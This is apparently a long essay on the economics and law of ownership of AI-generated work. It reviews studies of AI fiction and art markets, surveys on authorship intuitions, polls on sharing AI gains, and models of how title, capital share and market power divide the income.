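Self-published fiction is a harder case, because an author sells the text itself. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of each novel and matched the novels to daily sales records from a large publisher. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text.

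| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the top-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The sales and revenue columns cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days. Books with substantial AI text sold worse than average, but they were catching up. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these books took in $643,000 on 80,431 sales, or about $8 a copy, before Amazon's commission. Eight such books under the top-earning author name brought in $1.7 million.

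Lack of secure copyright did not stop these authors from publishing more. Of 385 who kept releasing books with substantial AI text, three-quarters published more per month than they had before they started releasing such books. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly released over 200 romance novels in one year under 21 names and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies per title, which may be a good return if a book takes an afternoon to write rather than months.

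The other authors' losses are harder to measure. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of sampled books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54 percent. Part of that drop comes from the books' age rather than from AI. The sample starts with books published in January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new, while many of those selling in 2026 were two or three years old, and old books usually sell less.

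Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the launch periods. Revenue per book rose in 2024, but in six of eight genres the 2025 releases earned less per book than the 2023 releases. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book fell in seven genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where these books earned 35 percent more and where AI text had arrived last and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking readers from human authors, but it could also arise if AI users chose genres that were already overcrowded.

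But these sales are weak evidence about a market without copyright, because nobody had labelled the AI text, and when a third of a novel is AI text, copyright still covers the other two-thirds.

### Markets where buyers knew

A large online image marketplace began admitting AI images in December 2022 and required sellers to label them, which gave customers better information. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared parts of the site that allowed these images with parts that did not, such as the market for pictures to illustrate news. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in the affected group, which removes trends common to both.

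Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports results from more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers. After AI-generated art entered the market, the number of images arriving each month rose by 78 percent, active sellers by 88 percent and total sales by 39 percent. Because the number of sellers grew faster than sales, the average seller probably made about a quarter fewer sales. Buyers got more variety and better quality. Artists who didn't use AI sold less, and their number fell by 23 percent. Goldberg thinks that those who left were probably the weaker ones.

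Buyers could see from the labels that copyright in these images was doubtful, and they still bought more. But someone who wants a picture for a pamphlet usually needs permission to use it and doesn't mind if a stranger uses it too, while a company choosing a logo would mind a great deal.

A Chinese platform where customers commission art offers an unusually clean experiment. On October 6, 2022, hackers stole and released an image generator from NovelAI, which had been charging subscribers $10 to $25 a month. The generator drew only in the style of Japanese animation, and until then Chinese artists had had little access to such tools. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared commissions for anime characters with commissions for wallpaper images, using 197,068 records from January 2022 to February 2023. They report that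 the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent.

Those three figures can't all be ordinary percentage changes, because a 64 percent lower price and 121 percent more orders would reduce revenue by about 20 percent. They are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which economists often use in such estimates, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. In that case, the price fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent.

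Most of the growth came from cheap personal commissions, while business orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the later orders, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that everyone can gain from generative AI. That conclusion is too optimistic, because the data end four months after the leak, when newcomers had hardly had time to build a reputation. Established artists also had to fill more than three orders to earn what they had previously earned from fewer than two, so whether they were better off depends on how much time the generator saved them.

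The evidence shows a market growing while the copyright status of its products was unsettled, because the records end nine months before the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user's copyright in *Li v. Liu*. However, the generators in both image markets date from late 2022. Artists had to work around the generators' mistakes, which gave skilled people an advantage that a better system may remove.

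### Artists who hold back their work

People can also stop publishing because they have lost control over whether their work is used to train a model. DeviantArt, an art-sharing website, launched the image generator DreamUp in November 2022 and by default made every artwork on the site available to train it. After an outcry, the site reversed the default within two days. Lin followed 6,835 artists whose work the site had featured, and compared digital artists with makers of jewelry, dolls and other crafts, whom image generators threaten less. Among artists who did not use AI, the comparison implied that digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works a month than they otherwise would have.

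The artists don't seem to have made less art. Among 1,467 who also posted on Instagram, Lin found a decline on DeviantArt but none on Instagram, relative to the craft makers. Judging by likes and comments, the works they kept off DeviantArt were no better or worse than their earlier work. So the 21 percent measures withholding from one website, not a fall in artistic production.

About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and those already on the site published 55 to 60 percent more after adopting it. AI users who joined later also published a lot, but their works got fewer downloads on average.

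Other platforms saw similar or larger reactions. Lin describes research on LOFTER, a Chinese site where artists published 40 to 50 percent fewer works after it introduced an AI generator. They did not return to their old rate when the site removed the tool. After a stock-photo site released 25,000 images for AI research, the photographers whose work it had included cut their new uploads by 40 percent. Kim, Jin and Lee found that illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as those from Pokémon, reduced their uploads the most. They also avoided the tags that AI images used and spread their work over more subjects.

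This matters for Yang and Zhang's scarce-data case, in which the next model depends on new human work. Even if artists go on creating, an AI company can't train on pictures they keep to themselves. But ownership of AI output would not obviously lead artists to share those pictures again, because they object to the use of their own work.

### Operas and wartime science books

The AI studies mostly measure what happened when a new technology arrived. The effect of copyright itself is easier to see in places where the law changed but the technology didn't.

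Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to some Italian states and not others. Giorcelli and Moser used that difference in *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020) to study 2,598 operas that premiered in eight states between 1770 and 1900. States that adopted copyright produced more operas, and their operas were more popular and durable. An army imposed the law, so these states are unlikely to have adopted it simply because their opera houses were already flourishing. Later extensions of the copyright term brought no comparable gain.

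That is good evidence for the incentive argument where a work takes months of skilled labor, and it also suggests that a modest right can provide most of the incentive. It is less useful for judging an advertisement that an agent makes for a few cents.

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) studies what happened when the US government let American publishers reprint science books whose copyrights belonged to Germans during the Second World War. Researchers then cited those books more often, including scientists at less wealthy institutions, who could now afford them. The books already existed, so the licenses could not discourage anyone from writing them. The same is true of most AI output once someone has made it, and the gain from wider use is then easier to establish than any loss of incentive.

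Smaller studies that Lin surveys also suggest that copyright reduces access. Nagaraj (2018) found that Wikipedia was more likely to cite issues of a baseball magazine that were out of copyright than issues still under it. Reimers (2019) found that stronger copyright meant higher book prices and fewer editions of each title.

Recorded music is perhaps the closest precedent for AI, because copyright protection weakened and costs fell at about the same time. Several studies found that file-sharing reduced music sales, though others found almost no effect. Yet Waldfogel (2012) found no significant change in the quality of new recordings after the file-sharing service Napster appeared. Cheaper recording and online distribution may have made up for lost income. If so, musicians needed less revenue to keep going, and Napster's history doesn't show that copyright was useless.

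### Production that costs almost nothing

None of these studies compares the same AI product, at the same cost, with and without copyright. Li, Cheah and Kim come closest, but the ruling they studied confirmed an existing policy. In February 2025, the US Copyright Office's economists still regarded the question as a subject for future research. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), published that month, includes a chapter on copyrightability and the demand that AI works might displace.

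Difference-in-differences will also become harder to use because it requires an unaffected group, and AI now makes wallpaper as easily as anime characters. Even in 2022 the groups may not have been separate. If ten artists had moved from the AI side of the image marketplace to the news side, one group would have shrunk by ten and the other would have grown by ten. The estimated loss would be twenty, although nobody had stopped working.

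Sales data also leave out whatever people make for themselves. One of the Bangladeshi freelancers said that small jobs, such as simple images, are now normally free. When a customer generates a picture instead of buying one, sales fall even though just as many pictures are made. A researcher who looked only at sales could mistake this for a drop in production and wrongly blame weak copyright.

People still did a good deal of the work in all of these markets. Novelists chose a genre and a price, and commissioned artists dealt with customers and corrected the pictures. Some of the Bangladeshi freelancers' clients built 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI and then got stuck. An agent that could finish the project and find buyers for it would remove most of the remaining labor cost, and with it the usual reason to think anyone needs a reward. It could also produce so many works that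 none earned enough to cover even a few dollars of computing. The evidence from 2022 to 2026 can't show which effect would be larger.

Novels, pictures and most software can be sold soon after an AI makes them, and buyers can judge them easily. The molecule in the running example needs years of trials before it can be sold, so the boom in AI fiction doesn't show whether a company would pay for those trials without a patent.

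## Surveys and experiments on who people think deserves ownership

The labor-desert argument appeals to a common intuition about what people deserve for their work. Researchers have begun to measure that intuition for AI output, mostly with pictures and short texts. Pollsters have also asked who should share in the money from AI.

### A competition for AI art

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) describes an online art competition with 432 people in the United States. Of these, 95 made a picture with the image generator DALL-E 3 and rated it. Another 169 made a picture, rated it, and then rated four pictures by people in the first group. The other 168 only rated pictures. Raters could see every prompt the creator had tried and how long the work took. The ten highest-scoring pictures each won $25 and a place in an online gallery.

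The median entrant generated only two pictures, and entrants spent just under six minutes on average. Participants still agreed slightly that the creators had used creativity (0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3) and effort (0.46), but were neutral about skill (−0.09). They also rated four possible authors and chose who should have the right to display and copy each picture, naming as many right-holders as they liked.

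| Claimant | Authorship (−3 to 3) | Should have commercial rights | Should have non-commercial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.51 | over 60% | over 60% |
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI model | 0.03 | about 19% | about 27% |
| Company that developed the model | −0.48 | about 33% | about 41% |
| Anyone | not asked | about 9% | 58% to display, 47% to copy |

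The bottom row best shows what people think of the public domain. A user can display and sell a public-domain picture too, so support for the user's rights doesn't show that people want to exclude anyone else. But only about 9 percent would let everyone use the picture commercially, while around half would let everyone use it non-commercially. Most people seem to want something like the Creative Commons licenses that bar commercial use. American law does nearly the opposite for raw output, letting a stranger print the picture on mugs and sell them.

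People may have supported the artists partly because the researchers told everyone beforehand that these models learn from pictures made by people, which is true but draws attention to the artists. The company's low rating is also hard to interpret, because a company is not a person and the researchers didn't ask about its engineers.

Lima and colleagues expected people to favor their own work, and with money at stake they did. Entrants scored their own pictures between 1.6 and 2 points higher, out of 10, than they scored other people's or than others scored theirs. Those who rated both kinds also saw more effort in their own. But they rated their own authorship 0.65 points lower than that of other users. They may have wanted to avoid blame if a picture infringed someone's copyright. Or, because they always rated their own picture first, they may have appreciated the user's role only after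 seeing how much other people's prompts differed.

Entrants showed no clear tendency to favor themselves when asked who should hold rights. Half the participants would give rights to the artists, but those rights were hypothetical, and nobody asked them to give the artists half of the real $25 prize.

### A tool or an agent

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning system, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the picture, and none to Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code Obvious appears to have reused. Obvious had told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

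In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether the way an AI is described affects who gets the credit. About 320 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read a story about the making of an AI artwork. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other as an artist acting by itself. Readers then rated each party's responsibility and divided $400,000 among the people involved, as an award if the picture had sold or as a fine if it had broken copyright law.

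Readers of the agent version gave less money to the artist and more to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm. The crowd's share, for the pictures that had trained the system, did not change significantly. Across both versions, the artist came first, followed by the curator who chose the final picture, the technologist and the crowd.

So the credit the artist lost went partly to the technologist, and there is no sign that any went to the people behind the training data. This could help model owners, which now market their products as agents. But the roles have changed since 2020. The artist in the story trained the system, which model owners now do, and today's user is closer to the curator. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a user and a company such as OpenAI.

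It is also unclear whether readers were responding to the wording or to the facts. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the agent version described the AI in more human terms and also as doing more on its own. Readers were right to pay the artist less if they inferred that the artist had done less, but if the human terms alone changed the payment, their judgments are a poor guide to what anyone deserves.

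The crowd came last in Epstein and colleagues' study, whereas in the competition the artists behind the training data did as well as users. One reason may be that Epstein and colleagues made people divide a fixed sum, so any money for the crowd had to come from someone else's share. People can name another right-holder without giving anyone else less.

### How much the person did

According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), Formosa and colleagues (2025) found that people assigned less authorship and responsibility to creators who had more outside help. The effect did not depend entirely on whether the help came from a person or an AI.

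He, Houde and Weisz (2025) gave people scenarios that varied what each partner contributed, how much, and whether the AI acted on request or on its own initiative. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports that all three affected how much credit people gave. Initiative is especially relevant to the agent in the running example, which decided by itself to offer a ranking service.

Users can also get credit for past work. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text if the model had been trained further on the user's earlier writing. This gives some support to Frazier's view that a personalized system is partly the product of its user's labor. Personalization did not significantly affect blame for harmful texts, with a partial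 exception in China.

In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025) separated the making of a picture from later changes to it. In their first study, 235 American undergraduates saw a picture that a fictional artist called Alex had supposedly either drawn or generated with AI. They then saw versions that Alex had left alone, altered slightly or altered dramatically by hand. They rated how transformative these versions were on a five-point scale, and the averages were 1.05, 1.95 and 3.66. The ratings did not differ significantly between originals drawn by Alex and originals generated with AI.

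A second study, with 119 students, also varied whether Alex had spent less than one hour, 10 hours or 100 hours on the original. The time had no significant effect on how transformative students found the changes, and they sometimes judged the result more creative when the original had taken less time.

Kamper and colleagues think these results challenge the US Copyright Office, which they say treats AI material as a flaw that no later human work can fix. This overstates the conflict, because the Office was willing to register Jason Allen's own changes to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The students paid little attention to how Alex had made the first picture, probably because they were comparing the second picture with it. If anything, their answers fit the American rule that people own what they add.

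### Signing work that doesn't feel like one's own

Psychologists use "psychological ownership" to mean the feeling that something is yours, whether or not you legally own it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), people wrote postcards with different amounts of AI help. They then rated statements such as "I am the main contributor to the content of this postcard" and moved a slider between "Me" and "AI" to show whom the text should belong to. When the AI wrote the whole message, participants felt little ownership but did not name the AI as its author.

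Users felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the model imitated their style, even though observers in the four-country experiment gave credit for personalization. The slider also had no position for the model owner, the people whose writing trained the model, or the public.

Other researchers have found the same gap between whether people feel a text is theirs and whether they sign it as their own. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) cites studies in which writers were far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator. This makes it even harder for the US Copyright Office to learn which parts a machine made. Users also have a reason not to disclose AI use, because people judge AI more harshly. Avery and Schuster found that people assigned more blame for an alleged copyright infringement when they believed the creator was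 an AI, according to the University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025).

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. The 64 usable responses, collected in August 2026, came mostly from highly educated people who use AI heavily, so the results are better for suggesting explanations than for estimating how common these feelings are.

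Respondents felt that work was theirs when they had led it, rewritten it or rejected bad drafts, but not when they had only approved it. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." A respondent who didn't understand the code an AI had written didn't consider it their work and felt no responsibility for fixing it. By these respondents' standard, the user in the running example has little claim to the lemma.

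However, people often felt strong ownership of things they might not have been able to make without AI. Only 42 percent were sure that, without AI, they could have done the task they felt they owned, compared with 63 percent for the task they felt they didn't own. One respondent had given up writing children's books for lack of illustrations, which AI later supplied. This fits Gordon's emphasis on purpose better than a theory that bases ownership on hours worked, since the tasks people disowned were often routine emails and formatting they had never wanted to do.

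Designers can also deliberately create a feeling of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) is about interfaces that get people to type more before the AI responds. A company could use such an interface to make its customers feel like authors, though the extra typing might not change the output much.

### Intuitions and the law

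These findings are most useful for predicting how people will react to a rule. A user who learns that a rival may legally sell copies of an AI picture will probably feel cheated, and may hide the AI's role next time. The public should accept the Beijing Internet Court's ruling for the user in *Li v. Liu* more easily than it would accept a British ruling that gave such a picture to the company behind the model.

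Lima and colleagues call for courts to reconsider their refusals of copyright. But the American rulings rest on what Congress meant in the 1976 Copyright Act, so these results would be more relevant to Congress than to the courts. Even for Congress, their value may be limited, because people who want to reward users may not have considered what they would then pay for the output.

People's judgments fit the labor-desert argument better when it rests on desert than when any mixing of labor is enough. Approving a draft takes some labor but doesn't make the draft feel like one's own. People give weight to control, purpose and understanding, which are closer to desert. They also think the artists behind the training data have a claim, and they are least willing to call the AI company an author.

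These findings don't prove that the intuitions are correct. Epstein and colleagues say they are reporting what people think, not who should be accountable. Still, philosophers who argue from examples such as Locke's acorns rely on readers to share their reactions. Someone who thinks the model owner deserves the output can't assume readers will agree and has to give a reason.

The experiments also do not cover the hardest case, which is who deserves $50,000 that an agent earned after a single instruction. They mostly concern people who typed a prompt, edited a picture or worked with an assistant.

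### Who should share the gains

Polls on the income from AI rarely mention legal title. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked American adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to different versions of the question. Support was 69 percent when the question attributed the proposal to "a Senator" and 64 percent when it named Senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

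That is a lot of support for taking half of some very valuable companies, but respondents could not answer "not sure". When they could choose that answer elsewhere in the survey, on a question about the motives behind AI companies' proposals, about a third did. A British poll shows how much this can matter. CHC's *An AI tax in the UK* reports that in May 2026 YouGov found 47 percent in favor of a tax on work done by AI and 20 percent against, which leaves a third on neither side.

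Support also looks weaker when people choose from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports another poll from June 2026, in which 1,000 American adults ticked any of seven policies they would ask for. The top choice, at only 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend. Free retraining got 37.3 percent, and 8.7 percent wanted the government to do nothing.

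Whether people prefer cash depends on the alternatives. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that a cash payment from a tax on AI profits was the first choice in nearly every group, though the youngest adults leaned toward public ownership stakes, share transfers and retraining. But Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that when a March 2026 survey asked 6,594 Americans how the government should protect people from job losses, they preferred creating good jobs to giving people money by 54 percent to 17.

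In the same survey, 58 percent put help for displaced workers ahead of incentives for tech companies, even if it limited the companies' profits, and 20 percent chose the incentives. The wording favored the first option, because the second had the companies making profits "while eliminating jobs in the US". Blue Rose also tests which messages win votes for Democrats.

The largest survey, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), covers 79 policies and comes from CSAIP, a group that promotes ways of sharing AI's gains. Respondents read a short case for and against each policy, then had to support or oppose it. More people supported than opposed 61 of the 79, but training and other workforce policies did significantly better than taxes or schemes for public ownership. CSAIP notes that taxes and ownership schemes are also the least familiar ideas, so opinion on them may change more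 as people hear about them.

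## Economic models of who gains under each rule

The owner of an output has the right to charge for it, but the income can still go to someone else if the owner had to pay most of the output's value for access to the AI that made it.

### Dividing the gain from one output

Suppose an AI agent can write a program worth 100 to society, and running the agent costs 10. If the law protects the program, its owner collects 60 from users, who gain the other 40. If anyone may copy it, the seller collects only 18 before copies drive the price down, and the public gains 82. For simplicity, everyone who wants the program gets it under either rule, so the total gain after the running cost is always 90. The numbers are illustrative.

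| Who has title | Who sells access to the AI | Users keep | Model owners keep | Public gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Competing model owners | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| User | A single model owner | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Model owner | Competing model owners | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Model owner | A single model owner | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Nobody | Competing model owners | 8 | 0 | 82 |
| Nobody | A single model owner | 0 | 8 | 82 |

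When model owners compete, they push the price of a run down to its cost of 10, and a user with title keeps 50 of the 60. A single model owner can charge just under 60 for the same run, because the user has no other supplier and still gains slightly by paying. The user's title then earns almost nothing. Yang and Zhang assume that the AI company makes no profit, so their results on creators' income apply to the competitive case.

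Removing copyright protection moves 42 to the public in both markets. That 42 comes from users if model owners compete, and from the model owner if there is only one. A dominant AI company therefore has a reason to want strong copyright for its customers, even if it never claims any output itself.

Public ownership of the program would not solve this problem. If a public fund hired the agent and owned the program, the public would get the whole gain of 90 as long as model owners competed. But a single model owner would charge the fund the same 60 it charges any other customer, leaving the public with 40.

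All of this assumes that someone makes the program. If a run cost 25, nobody would pay for it without protection, since the program would bring in only 18, and the public would lose its 82. With protection, the user or the model owner would still get 35 and the public 40. With cheap agents, more and more advertisements and programs cost less than 18 to make, but a drug that needs clinical trials costs far more.

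### If the model owner takes title instead

The figures are the same whether the user or the model owner gets title. A single model owner with title can give the user free access, pay the running cost of 10 and collect the 60, which leaves it with the same 50 it would have earned by charging for access. If several model owners compete, one can offer the user 5 for the task, another can offer 10, and the bidding continues until the user gets all 50, as the Coase theorem predicts.

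The bidding works less well when nobody knows what a run will produce. Suppose one run in a thousand finds a molecule that earns 50,000 after costs and the others earn nothing, so the average is 50. If users have title, one user in a thousand gets 50,000. If competing model owners have title, every user gets a discount worth 50. Users gain the same on average under either rule, but under the second the model owners hold all the patents and decide who may use them. A drug company can bargain over this, as it would in a result-sharing contract, but someone with a 20-dollar subscription accepts whatever terms the model owner offers.

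Ownership also matters when users are locked in because they have built their files and routines around one service. If moving would cost a user 20, the model owner can raise the price of the next run from 10 to nearly 30, even though it has rivals. Moving would cost much more if the model owner also owned the user's old programs, because the user could not take them along.

Some output can earn money even if nobody holds title to it. A program that stays on the user's server might bring in close to 60, as long as nobody copies it. A service, like the one in the running example, doesn't need title either. A model owner that can read its customers' output may learn how much they could pay.

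The two rules also produce different results as human input falls. Competing model owners offer the user 50 only because they need the user's task. Once an agent can find its own tasks, a model owner can run it without a customer. Even if the model owner still sells access, many other people can type the same prompt and compete for the same molecule. The gain then goes to whoever controls something the others can't easily get, such as computing power, a laboratory or the money for trials.

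### Companies and their creative workers

The user is often a company, so the table doesn't show how gains are divided between the company and the people it pays. Tang (2025), in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, argues that legal scholars have focused on how many works and inventions the law encourages and have neglected the workers who make them. She would deny copyright to AI-generated works to protect those workers, without claiming that human creativity is unique.

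The numbers above illustrate her argument. A studio needs a script, which brings in 60 with copyright and 18 without. An AI script costs 10. If the law protects AI scripts, the studio gains 50 by using one, so it will hire a writer only for less than 10. If the law protects only human scripts, the studio gains only 8 from an AI script, so it will pay a writer up to 52.

Large studios seem to have made the same calculation. According to Tang, the Motion Picture Association told the US Copyright Office that prompting should be able to produce copyrightable works, and studios objected to having to disclose AI material. These companies have usually treated new technology as a threat to their copyrights, but they welcomed AI while writers and actors went on strike over it.

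The interests of publishers and authors also diverged in *United States v. Bertelsmann*, the 2022 case in which a court blocked the merger of Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster. The merged company would have had 49 percent of the market for the rights to the books that publishers expect to sell best, and the judge concluded that it would pay their authors smaller advances. The government did not have to show that readers would pay more.

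However, denying copyright to AI works protects jobs only partially. A studio that used to pay ten writers could generate ten scripts and pay one writer to revise them enough to earn some copyright. The rule does nothing for translators or bookkeepers, whose employers rarely need copyright in their work. Protecting the writer's job also leaves viewers worse off, since the public gains 40 from the script if the studio hires the writer, but 82 if it uses AI and anyone may copy the result.

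### How wages lose their share

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) describe two main ways AI can affect inequality. Innovators may earn a surplus, and the technology changes what labor and capital are worth. Rules on who owns AI output mostly affect the innovators' surplus. A translator whose pay falls because AI translates more cheaply loses just as much if every machine translation is in the public domain.

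Capital here means everything productive except labor, including buildings, chips and robots. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that its share of income in rich countries has historically ranged between 20 and 40 percent. Workers received the rest, largely because capital needed them. A delivery company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van, and if every company keeps buying vans, drivers become more valuable and vans less so. But if the vans drive themselves, the eleventh may be nearly as useful as the first.

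Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula,

capital income ÷ labor income = b × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and b a constant. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 11 percent. If σ is 2, it rises to 50 percent, and after a hundredfold increase it would be 83 percent.

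Past evidence points to a low σ. Trammell and Patel cite a review that found, across 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, that capital had not been a good substitute for labor in the US economy. They therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to argue in 2013 that capital accumulation by the rich had by itself long been widening inequality. Advanced AI and robots would raise σ because they would do the work that capital has needed people to do.

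Free output would help people whose wages disappear, but it would cover only some of their expenses. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even if its benefit is immense, while energy, land and minerals may stay scarce. The public's 82 in the table is the value of having the program, not income that people could spend on rent.

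### Owning wealth before the change

Automation can make the rich richer even if it doesn't change who owns what. In the theory set out in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), automation raises the return on wealth, and wages stagnate as part of the same change. Over thirty years, a fortune left to grow becomes 4.3 times as large at 5 percent a year and 7.6 times as large at 7 percent, while someone without savings gains nothing from either return. *Uneven Growth* attributes part of the observed rise in inequality to automation, so the mechanism does not require machines to replace everyone.

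Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, examines how people might behave if they expected complete replacement. In his model, AI arrives at an unknown date and takes over all human labor. Households then receive the income from AI labor according to the wealth they held when it arrived. A household's share is proportional to

(its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ.

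The parameter λ determines how much earlier wealth counts. Take three households with wealth of 1, 2 and 7.

| | Wealth 1 | Wealth 2 | Wealth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| λ = 1 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| λ = 2 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

At λ = 0, AI labor is distributed as if the government gave every household an AI worker to replace its human one. At λ = 1, it is distributed in proportion to wealth. Maresca thinks λ could well be above 1, because the richest may gain disproportionate control of AI.

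If households expect λ to be 1, they try to get richer before AI arrives. Lending money means giving up capital that would have brought a claim on AI labor, so lenders demand higher interest. One-year rates start at 9.85 percent under one set of forecasts of AI's arrival and 16.34 percent under another, compared with about 3 percent at λ = 0. The extra saving is wasted in one sense. Because the households in the model are identical and all save more, none gets ahead of the others, and all have consumed less.

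Maresca concedes that the predicted saving is extreme, initially around 80 percent of output. Real households couldn't save that much, and most do not plan around AI forecasts. The model also treats all households as identical, so it cannot show the shares of rich and poor diverging. Its most useful part may be λ, which he assumes and does not explain. Title to individual outputs is only one influence on λ, alongside taxes, market power and the ownership of AI companies.

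### Whether capital takes everything

Trammell and Patel measure inequality between rich and poor with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income figure would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

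They expect a figure worse than 0.75 because people own different kinds of wealth. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. Robots would make companies more productive but not these homes, and 42 percent of Americans owned no company shares in 2022. Small investors may also be unable to invest in the fastest-growing AI companies while those companies are private. Private companies accounted for 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent when the essay was written.

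Over generations, the gap would widen further if the rich saved more and earned higher returns. Talented people without money could no longer catch up by working, nor could poor countries by combining imported machines with cheap labor. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the heirs of whoever was richest at the start, or to those among them who saved the most.

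Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labor share of zero is a very special case. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labor forever. That growth requires the return on one more machine to stay above what investors demand, however many machines exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new investment in chips has to earn 33 percent a year.

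The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because chips lose value quickly when a dollar soon buys much better ones. The world's computing capacity can therefore grow rapidly even as old chips become worthless. Albrecht's claim that the labor share could settle above zero is stronger. He finds a capital share of 60 or 70 percent plausible. But that would be a drastic change for people who live on wages, and inequality could become extreme long before the labor share reached zero.

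### Whether model owners will hold market power

The income from capital could go to model owners, chip makers, landowners or millions of small shareholders. How much model owners gain depends largely on whether they continue to face competition. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have warned that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. This means C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of supplying quantity Q. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Its customers also provide data that may improve the model and attract more customers.

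Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that a leading model costs around $1 billion to train and perhaps $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. Followers also pay far less than leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months, so matching a billion-dollar model two years later would cost about $125 million. Companies now improve their models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good engineers than on data from many users.

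Falling prices support them. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for its o3 model in April 2025, and $1.25 for a better model that August. In late 2026, the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, and Amazon released another downloadable model in December. On Amazon's own coding test, it passed 65 percent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

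OpenAI does not look like a monopolist either, though its losses are ambiguous evidence. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mostly to investment in research and growth, and investors may be willing to finance them because they expect market power later.

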